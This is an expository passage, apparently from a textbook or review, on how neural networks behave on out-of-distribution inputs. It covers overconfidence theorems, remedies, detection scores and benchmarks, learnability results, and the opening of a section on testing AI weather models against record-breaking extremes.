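2. One class has the steepest slope, so its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
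3. Softmax depends on the exponentials of these leads, so the probabilities of all the other classes shrink to zero.

"Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the steepest slope. If the rows differ, the set of such inputs has zero volume. If two rows were identical, the scores of those two classes would differ by a fixed amount throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

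The simplest case is a two-class model with a single logit equal to *x*, which gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). This probability is 0.88 at *x* = 2, 0.99995 at *x* = 10, and within about one part in ten trillion of 1 at *x* = 30. If all the training inputs were between −2 and 2, this confidence would have no basis in the data, because it comes from extending a straight line beyond their range. Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger values of *x*. With a temperature of 5, the model reaches 0.99995 at *x* = 50 instead of *x* = 10.

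A radial basis function network, by contrast, gives each of the *K* classes a probability close to 1/*K* when the input is far from all the training points. Each class's score is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ·distance²), one for each training point, so every score is close to zero when all the distances are large. Hein and colleagues prove this result too, and give an explicit distance beyond which it holds.

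They also measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values in images of random noise before an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

Most of these inputs are not valid images, because pixel values have a maximum. The theorem does not directly apply to inputs with a limited range, which is an important restriction because cameras and most medical instruments produce such inputs. But when Hein and colleagues moved the scaled inputs back into the valid range, 98.7% to 99.9% of them still received a confidence above 95%.

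### Two remedies

The remedy that Hein and colleagues propose is to train the network to be unsure about noise. Their method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), adds a term to the loss:

average loss on the training examples + λ·E[max over *u* near *Z* of log(highest class probability at *u*)].

Here *Z* is a random noise image, and *u* ranges over all images whose pixels differ from those of *Z* by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training algorithm searches near each noise image for the point of highest confidence and lowers the confidence there.

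On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training had an average confidence of 0.825 on noise images and 1.000 on noise that a search had altered to raise confidence. Adding unaltered noise to the training lowered these averages to 0.100, the minimum possible with ten classes, and 0.985. ACET, which trains on the altered noise, lowered them to 0.100 and 0.112. Its error rate on ordinary test images was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for ordinary training. However, average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other kinds of object, was 0.764 with and without ACET.

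ACET offers no guarantee far from the data, because the network is still a ReLU network and the theorem still applies. With ACET, the scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit network, but only from 28.1 to 49.8 for house numbers, and not at all for CIFAR-100.

A guarantee requires a change to the network's form. One might add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and train it on assorted other images. In a ReLU network, though, the logit of this class is also a straight line far out, and another class may have a steeper one. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, therefore compute the extra logit from squares. If *G*(*x*) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer, an ordinary class has the logit *w*·*G*(*x*) + *b*, and the extra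 class has

*w*·*G*(*x*)² + *b*, with every entry of *w* positive,

where *G*(*x*)² means that each number is squared. A square eventually overtakes any straight line. Suppose we add an extra class with logit 0.1*x*² − 3 to the two-class example. The first class now has a probability of 0.87 at *x* = 2, almost as before, and 0.95 at *x* = 10. At 30 the extra class takes practically all the probability.

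Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network with this design, the probability of an original class cannot approach 1 as one scales up an input, although this result alone would allow it to approach 0.99. They also prove that for ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in the earlier theorem, the extra class has the highest probability in the limit for almost every input.

To test this, they scaled random inputs by 10,000 and set each detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. With the new design, none of the scaled inputs passed as familiar on any of five datasets, whereas at least 99.4% passed with standard networks, so the squares matter far from the training data. On realistic unfamiliar images, 6.0% passed for CIFAR-10 with the new design, compared with 51.1% for a standard network. With an ordinary extra class, 5.7% passed, so the improvement on realistic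 images probably comes from the 300,000 additional training images that both methods used.

Rashid and colleagues add that the theorem does not apply to networks with layer normalisation, because their logits stay bounded. But bounded logits can still produce very high confidence. With two classes, for example, a logit difference of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

### Drift towards the average answer

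So far, neural networks look like the models most likely to be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something more reassuring. As inputs became less familiar, the predictions of many networks moved towards one constant, and it was often close to the best constant prediction, the value *c* that minimises the average training loss

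(1/*m*) · Σ *L*(*c*, *y*ᵢ).

For squared error, the best constant prediction is the average label, which is 5 in our example. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so a network with ten equally common classes would drift towards 10% for each. Kang and colleagues also used a loss for networks that predict a mean and a standard deviation. The best constant for that loss is the overall mean with a large standard deviation, so the predicted uncertainty grows as the network drifts towards it.

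The experiments covered these three losses and eight datasets, including everyday photographs, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. Some shifts were artificial, such as blur or noise, and others were natural, such as sketches in place of photographs or skin images from patients in another country. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. Each test set's score was the average probability this classifier gave that its examples came from the test set, from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. The network's predictions tended to be closer to the best constant on test sets with higher scores.

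Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the growing influence of biases, the constants that each layer adds after multiplying its input by a weight matrix. Training makes the weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which training examples vary. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with these directions, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the remaining biases gave an output close to the best constant prediction. They saw similar patterns in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither.

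Predictions did not always move towards the constant. When an algorithm altered handwritten digits to mislead the network, predictions moved away from the constant and the internal signal grew stronger. The predictions of a network that estimates age from faces moved towards the constant when the images were blurry, but away from it when they contained scattered bright and dark pixels. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled images, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learnt to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

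The measurements also have weaknesses. A test set containing only one familiar kind of training example would get a high score for unfamiliarity, even though the network would handle it well. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to enlarge the shift. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could produce part of the drift.

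Developers can make use of the drift towards the best constant prediction by choosing what that constant is. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action on CIFAR-10, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. This is lower than the 0 for abstaining, so the best constant favours abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network abstained more often. A standard classifier never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

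The best constant prediction is not necessarily safe, though. For a patient very unlike those in its training data, a sepsis network that drifted towards the average would predict roughly the hospital's overall sepsis rate, which would be unlikely to trigger an alarm.

### Do the two results conflict?

The finding of Kang and colleagues is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because the two concern different kinds of input. The theorem describes what happens when one multiplies an input by ever larger numbers. Kang and colleagues mostly tested images with ordinary pixel values, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size. They present their finding as a challenge to the belief that networks are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and they cite the theorem among the work on overconfidence.

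Their explanation suggests how both can happen in one network. An unfamiliar image may produce only a hundredth of the usual signal in a late layer, so the biases dominate. If we multiply the pixel values by ten thousand, that weak signal grows roughly in proportion, and the biases no longer matter. Ziomek and colleagues offer a similar account for very wide ReLU networks with many inputs, whose outputs may be nearly constant at moderate distances and grow only further out.

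Hein and colleagues measured both effects. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on familiar test images, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.764 on CIFAR-100 photographs. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but stayed far above the 0.1 of the best constant prediction. On noise altered to raise confidence, the average was 1.000, even though every pixel was within the valid range. This matches the exception Kang and colleagues found for altered digits, so limiting pixel values does not by itself prevent near-certain answers to meaningless images.

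Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs or how strong it will be. An engineer who wants to rely on the drift would have to test her network on each kind of unfamiliar input she expects. The face example suggests that a test with blurry images may reveal little about noisy ones.

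## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model may be badly wrong about an unfamiliar input, so an obvious precaution is to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the prediction. A detector does this with a score *s*(*x*), a number that should be high for familiar inputs and low for OOD ones, and a threshold λ:

accept *x* if *s*(*x*) ≥ λ, and flag it otherwise.

Most detectors compute the score from an existing classifier and leave its predictions unchanged. Developers rarely know what the OOD inputs will look like, so they choose the threshold λ using familiar data, often so that the detector accepts 95% of it.

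The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, which here compares a random familiar input A with a random OOD input B:

AUROC = P(*s*(A) > *s*(B)) + ½·P(*s*(A) = *s*(B)).

Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar input scores higher in five of the six familiar-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Researchers therefore also report a miss rate called FPR@95, which is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

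### The main scores

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, or maximum softmax probability:

*s*(*x*) = max over *k* of the softmax probability of class *k*.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 that an input be flagged as unfamiliar when the network's highest class probability is low, and this is still the standard baseline. It relies on the network spreading its probability over several classes when an input fits none of them well. This often happens, but Hein and colleagues proved that confidence can also approach 1 far from the training data.

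Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score also uses their overall level:

*s*(*x*) = *T*·log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ/*T*),

where *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k* and *T* is a temperature, often set to 1. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.84, and so do logits of 0, −2 and −3. But the energy score is 3.17 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. If an input has none of the features that raise any class's logit, all its logits should be low, and the energy score will reflect this even when the confidence does not.

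Another family of detectors uses the network's features, which are the numbers in its last hidden layer. Write *e*(*x*) for the features of *x*, μ_c for the average features of training examples in class *c*, and Cov for the covariance matrix of the features within classes. The Mahalanobis score is

*s*(*x*) = −min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c).

This score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, with a minus sign so that close inputs score high. Like leverage, it measures distance relative to the spread of the data. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a deviation of 5 units in the first feature adds 25 to the squared distance, and the same deviation in the second adds 1.

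An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, for example with different random seeds. If the members disagree about an input, the training data probably did not settle the answer. The entropy H of a list of class probabilities measures how spread out they are, and the ensemble's total uncertainty has two parts:

H(average probabilities) = average of each member's H + disagreement.

Suppose one member of an ensemble is certain that a picture shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog. Their average prediction is 50% for each, which has an entropy of 0.69. The disagreement is this entropy minus the average of the members' own entropies. Each member's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both members give 50% to each class, the entropy of their average is again 0.69, but so is each member's own entropy, and the disagreement is zero. Researchers use the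 disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that further knowledge could remove.

Finally, a generative model can detect unfamiliar inputs without class labels. It estimates the density *p*(*x*) of the training inputs and uses log *p*(*x*) as the score. This seems the most direct method, since it flags inputs that the training distribution rarely produces.

### Results on benchmarks

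*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 21 detectors on eight classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table shows results for the most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, using the best detector for each set of OOD pictures.

| OOD pictures | Lowest miss rate | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
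| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The new set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation data that show none of the 1,000 classes and were included because of labelling mistakes. One shows a small fish called a Denison barb, labelled "electric ray". The best combination of supervised classifier and detector, which used a different classifier from the one in the table, still missed 64.4% of the new set.

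These pictures are hard because the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already missed each one. A deployed system will usually receive easier ones. On the other hand, Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results, which a developer cannot do. The figures for some older sets understate how well detectors work, because those sets contain pictures that do show an ImageNet class. Every picture in NINCO and ImageNet-OOD was checked to avoid this.

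IN1k-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k have almost the same AUROC, but their miss rates differ by 17 points. Anyone using a detector at a particular threshold therefore needs to know how it performs at that threshold as well as its AUROC.

Detection tends to be harder when the OOD inputs resemble the known classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that its detector reaches an AUROC of 0.967 on pictures of textures but 0.842 on NINCO. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that scores computed from an already trained classifier often plateau on such near-OOD inputs.

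No detector is best on every kind of unfamiliar input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that, with ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score had a slightly higher AUROC than the energy score on textures (0.898 versus 0.887) but a much lower one on iNaturalist images (0.637 versus 0.906).

The best detector also depends on how the developers trained the network. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested 21 detectors on 56 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. The match between detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either explained alone. A method called ASH, which prunes and rescales a network's features before computing a score, was among the best on these networks. But *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026)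 reports that ASH's average AUROC was 0.454, worse than guessing, on Swin-T, a network of a different design. A hospital that buys a detector with a good published score should therefore test it on its own classifier.

### When OOD inputs are rare

AUROC always compares one familiar input with one OOD input, so it does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. The value of an alarm does. If a fraction π of inputs is OOD, and a detector flags a fraction *t* of OOD inputs and a fraction *u* of familiar ones, then

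P(OOD given an alarm) = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*u*).

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 80% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar inputs. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, about 1.6%, are real. If 1 input in 10 were OOD, 64% of the alarms would be real.

This detector is good by benchmark standards. If the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.96, about the same as the best result on NINCO. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but a threshold strict enough for half of the alarms to be real would catch only about 12% of OOD inputs.

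### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution, and that better scores cannot fix this. Confidence and energy measure how uncertain the label is, and the Mahalanobis score measures how far the input's features are from those of the training examples.

A label can be uncertain even when the input is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and a network's confidence tends to be low on them because more than one label is right. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on the logits separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Confidence can also be high on an OOD input. Confidence on pictures of striped textures was indistinguishable from confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the detectors did no better than chance at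 telling them apart.

Detection methods that use a network's features can also fail. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks without the features that separate cats from dogs, so training does not require it to learn them.

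Li and colleagues tested how much of this error any detector could avoid. For each of four ImageNet networks, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate the features of familiar pictures from those of OOD pictures. The oracle learned from OOD examples, which a real detector doesn't get, but it still could not fully separate the harder sets, such as ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate more of the pictures, but the result shows that some of the information is missing from the features or hard to extract.

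Other errors arise even though the features contain the information needed to detect OOD pictures. A network has hundreds or thousands of features, and only a few of them may distinguish a given kind of OOD picture, but the Mahalanobis score uses every feature. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which data vary most, to familiar and OOD pictures together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 combinations, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average.

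But a developer could not choose which combinations to keep without examples of the OOD pictures. The best selection for one set of pictures also did not carry over to others. With one network, keeping the 32 combinations that suited ImageNet-OOD made it considerably harder to detect textures and iNaturalist pictures.

Rozumnyi and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures and captions can detect OOD objects much better when given the objects' correct names. Such a network can measure how well a picture matches any written name. Their detector adds up a picture's similarity to the 1,000 ImageNet names, then divides this by its total similarity to those names and a list of other names. When a language model suggested the other names, the best network missed 51.3% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. When the list contained the correct names of the OOD objects, it missed 6.0%.

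### Attempted repairs

One repair is to show the network some OOD examples in training. Outlier exposure adds a term to the loss that pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on a collection of outliers:

average loss on training examples + λ·average loss on outliers, with "all classes equally likely" as the target.

(Here λ is a weight, not the detector's threshold.) Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their tests for new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers they used. In *AOE* (2026), a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.999 on pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, but 0.767 on CIFAR-10. The first figure may be so high only because the training outliers resembled the Tiny ImageNet pictures.

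Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy under covariate shift, such as when pictures of familiar classes change in style or quality. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on such pictures by over 10%. The network could have classified them correctly, but training it to be uncertain about unusual pictures made it wrong more often.

Adding an extra class for "anything else" can also fail when unfamiliar inputs are closely related to the familiar classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the familiar classes.

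Li and colleagues argue that disagreement among the models in an ensemble cannot measure whether an input is OOD. With unlimited familiar data, they reason, all plausible models would agree, yet OOD inputs would still exist. They tested this by training a final linear layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks from fixed features, and averaging over plausible weights for that layer. Detection became worse as they added training data.

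This argument assumes that enough data will determine the model's predictions on every input. That is true of a single linear layer on fixed features, if the features vary enough, but not of flexible models in general. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 on plenty of data, and the copies still disagreed widely on ObjectNet. Ensembles can therefore remain informative even with a lot of training data. A more serious weakness is that all the members of an ensemble may rely on the same shortcut feature and agree on a wrong answer.

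Detection improves slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks of different sizes on ImageNet-OOD. The largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, still had an oracle AUROC below 0.95. The best ordinary detector scored lower than the oracle on every network, and much of the gap disappeared when Li and colleagues used OOD examples to choose the relevant features.

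Generative models have a problem of their own. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *x* is OOD depends on the ratio

*p*(*x* given OOD) / *p*(*x* given familiar),

and a generative model estimates only the bottom half. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect generative model of the familiar inputs gives low scores to values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. Ranking inputs simply by their size gives 0.92, because the OOD inputs are all on one side. A model that wrongly placed the familiar mean at a very large negative number would rank them this way, so a terrible model of the data makes a better detector.

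Li and colleagues found the same thing with real features. They fitted normal distributions to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, and detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse. A density also depends on the scale used to record the data. If a hospital records the logarithm of a blood count instead of the count, different patients may have the lowest density, although the ratio above stays the same.

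### How much the critique matters

A detector's score can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing. EVA02-L with its best detector let through only 1.2% of the plant pictures, which matters if a classifier may receive pictures of plants. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also argue that detection works reasonably well in practice. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes do well on benchmarks, but dispute that good results on known OOD sets tell us much about the next one. The evidence favours them on this point, because results vary so much between sets, networks and detectors.

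Users may not want to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in the first place. A sepsis model may predict well for a 50-year-old patient at a second hospital even though he is OOD. His doctor wants to know whether the prediction is likely to be wrong, and the uncertainty of the label is a sensible measure of that.

The best detector can depend on whether the aim is to catch a network's mistakes or to notice new kinds of picture. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well each score separated a network's wrong answers on familiar pictures from its right ones. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.848, while GRAM, a score based on correlations between features in many layers, had 0.500, which is no better than chance. But when the task was to separate OOD pictures from familiar ones that the network had misclassified, GRAM scored 0.897 and confidence only 0.677.

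This also changes how we should count false alarms. In the example with 5,075 alarms, suppose the classifier was wrong about a third of the 4,995 familiar inputs that the detector flagged. Then 1,665 of the supposedly false alarms flagged real mistakes. Together with the 80 OOD inputs, about 34% of the alarms were worth raising, compared with 1.6% if we count only the OOD inputs.

Li and colleagues took a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave it sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI. Confidence-based detectors accepted more than 95% of these pairs, which counts as a failure to detect out-of-distribution inputs. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well have labelled most of the pairs correctly.

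A detector that misses an input from a new class also misses an error. If a network has no class for dogs, for example, every answer it gives for a dog is wrong. A confidence score cannot catch these errors when the network is confident in its answer.

### What familiar data can teach a detector

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone. They call a pair of distributions, one familiar and one OOD, a domain. The algorithm receives *n* labelled examples from the familiar distribution and returns a rule *h*, which classifies familiar inputs and flags OOD ones. If a fraction α of future inputs is OOD, the rule's risk is

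R_α(*h*) = (1 − α)·R_in(*h*) + α·R_out(*h*),

where R_in is its average loss on familiar inputs and R_out its average loss on OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a family of domains if, as *n* grows, some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk that any available rule can achieve. One rate of improvement must hold for every domain in the family.

Fang and colleagues prove that this requires, for every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

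min R_α(*h*) = (1 − α)·min R_in(*h*) + α·min R_out(*h*).

Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, a value that rules may approach without reaching. The right-hand side allows one rule for the familiar inputs and a different rule for the OOD inputs. The equation therefore means that a single rule can do both jobs as well as two specialised ones. The algorithm needs such a rule because its training data contain no information about α, so what it returns must work whether OOD inputs are very rare or very common.

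This condition fails when the distributions overlap, as in the earlier example of two normal distributions with means 0 and 2. Suppose each error counts as a loss of 1. The right-hand side is then zero, because a rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and a rule that flags everything makes none on OOD inputs. But no single rule can avoid errors where the distributions overlap. If half of the inputs are OOD, the best rule flags everything above 1 and is wrong 16% of the time.

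The best cut-off also depends on α. It is 1 + ½·ln((1 − α)/α), which equals 1 when half of the inputs are OOD and 4.45 when 1 in 1,000 is. At 4.45, the rule catches less than 1% of the OOD inputs, but they are so rare that a lower cut-off would add more false alarms than correct detections. The algorithm cannot find the right cut-off because its training data look the same in both cases.

AUROC does not depend on α, but overlap can still prevent learning. Suppose the OOD inputs have a mean of either 2 or −2. Ranking inputs by their value is best in the first case and the reverse ranking is best in the second, each with an AUROC of 0.92. If the OOD inputs are an even mixture of the two, the best score is the distance from 0, with an AUROC of 0.86. Fang and colleagues prove that learnability would require the best AUROC for the mixture to equal the average of the two separate ones, which is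 0.92. Because the mixture's best AUROC is lower, no algorithm can learn the best ranking for every domain in this family.

It follows that detection is not learnable for the family of all domains, except in trivial cases such as when only one rule is available. One might hope that it becomes learnable when familiar and OOD inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues show that it often does not. Their theorem applies when the available rules have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many inputs a set of rules can divide up in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size normally meet this condition. For some domains, such a set contains no rule that separates the familiar inputs from the OOD ones, even though they do not overlap. (The theorem also assumes that some rule can flag any given input and that rules can accept infinitely many.)

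Several restrictions make detection learnable again:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** If familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap, a large enough network can learn to separate them. Digital pictures technically qualify, but the number of possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels has more than 7,000 digits, so this is little practical comfort.
- **Finitely many familiar distributions.** Detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one rule is nearly optimal both for it and for every OOD distribution that may accompany it. The inputs must also lie in a bounded region.
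- **No thin spots.** An even mixture of familiar and OOD inputs has a density between fixed positive limits throughout a known region of finite size, and some available rule makes no errors. Parts of the region with no familiar examples must then contain OOD inputs. The rules must also not be too flexible.
- **A gap.** Familiar and OOD inputs are more than some distance τ apart, within a bounded region.

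We can reasonably describe far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as separated from familiar ones by a gap between the distributions. Near OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and Fang and colleagues leave open when a detector can learn to find these near inputs. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### A weaker kind of learning

Garov and Chaudhuri get more encouraging results by relaxing what "learnable" means. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every domain in the family. Non-uniform learnability lets the sample size depend on the domain, as long as the algorithm eventually stops and returns a good rule.

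Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over a line segment of unknown length, and every OOD input is more than one unit away from it. A cautious algorithm accepts only inputs within one unit of a training example, so it never accepts an OOD input. With 100 examples, it will accept nearly all familiar inputs if the segment is 10 units long, but at most 0.02% of them if the segment is a million units long. No fixed sample size is enough for every length, so detection is not uniformly learnable. But the algorithm can check what share of fresh familiar inputs its rule accepts and collect more data until that share is high enough, which will eventually happen whatever the segment's length.

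This is a case of a general procedure. The algorithm considers every domain that could have produced its training examples, and accepts only those inputs that cannot be OOD in any of them. What it can learn in this way depends on what we assume about the domains:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
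| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The smoothness result is the most interesting for near OOD inputs because it does not require a gap between familiar and OOD inputs. If the OOD density is zero throughout the familiar region and cannot rise suddenly, few OOD inputs can lie close to that region. The algorithm can therefore accept small neighbourhoods around its training examples with little risk, but this requires a known limit on how fast the OOD density can change.

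The result in the first row strengthens the earlier impossibility result and disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They conjectured that detection is uniformly learnable whenever some available rule makes no errors and the rules are simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses very simple rules, with a VC dimension of 1, that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If OOD inputs always equal the missing number, no finite sample of familiar numbers is enough to identify it.

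Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data have some of these helpful properties, and because benchmarks contain average cases while the theorems concern the worst ones. This is plausible, but they do not test it on real data. A developer who wants the guarantee must also know that her data satisfy the assumptions, and she cannot learn from familiar examples alone how far away the OOD inputs will be.

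Even where a guarantee applies, the amount of data needed can be impractically large. When the familiar region is convex and familiar inputs have a probability density, the algorithm accepts everything inside the convex hull of its training examples. If familiar inputs are spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues' theorem implies that a detector with a million examples would flag almost every familiar input it received.

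## Measuring errors beyond the training range, with weather forecasting as the test case

A detector can flag an unfamiliar input, but it does not show how wrong the model's prediction will be. Measuring that error requires comparing the model's predictions with labelled cases from the new setting. The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy from an ordinary test set to one from the new setting. For ResNet-50, the drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet was 50 percentage points.

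The new cases may be harder for any model, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% accurate at the hospital that supplied its training data and 78% accurate at a second hospital. If a model trained on plenty of data from the second hospital reaches only 80% there, then 10 points of the 12-point drop are due to harder cases and 2 to unfamiliarity. This comparison needs a large labelled dataset from the new setting, which is expensive to collect.

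An average can also hide a group that the model serves badly, so researchers report the worst-group error:

max over groups *g* of the average loss in *g*.

If a model is wrong for 30% of a group that makes up 5% of patients, and for 2% of the other patients, its overall error is 3.4% and its worst-group error is 30%. Worst-group error is unreliable when groups are small. If there are twenty groups of 40 patients and the true error is 10% in every group, the highest error measured in any group will typically be about 20%, because chance raises the measured error in some groups.

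A test set labelled out-of-distribution may still lie almost entirely within the range of the training data. Next year's weather will have a slightly different distribution from that of the past forty years, but most days will resemble earlier ones. A small drop in accuracy on such a test set is therefore weak evidence that a model can extrapolate.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image classifiers before and after a shift and found that the two accuracies often lay close to a straight line. The line appears once both accuracies are rescaled with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function:

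Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = *a*·Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift) + *b*.

For example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, a model with 84% accuracy before the shift has 69% after it, and a model with 98% before has 94% after. If such a line holds, developers can choose between models by their ordinary test scores, even though every model does worse after the shift. The pattern held for several sets of everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, but not for tissue images from different hospitals or for some artificial distortions.

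How far the pattern extends is disputed. In the later paper *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets for subsets that break the pattern. They found subsets, some larger than half of a test set, in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Such a search will find some exceptions by chance, but large, coherent subsets are hard to dismiss. The pattern also reversed in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks, where a stronger hospital cue raised the internal score and lowered the external one, and in some of Rubachev and colleagues' tabular models as the training data grew.

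The line also describes averages over whole test sets, which contain few extreme cases. Weather forecasting is a good place to study extremes because researchers can check every forecast within days, there are millions of forecasts, and those based on the laws of physics give an idea of how hard each case was.

### Records as a test of extrapolation

An AI weather model is a supervised predictive model that takes the state of the atmosphere as input and outputs the state some hours later. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Developers train a neural network on about forty years of past weather, typically to predict 6 to 24 hours ahead, and produce longer forecasts by feeding its output back in as the next input. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations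 with a physics-based model.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three such models with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The three models are GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi (a group at Fudan University).

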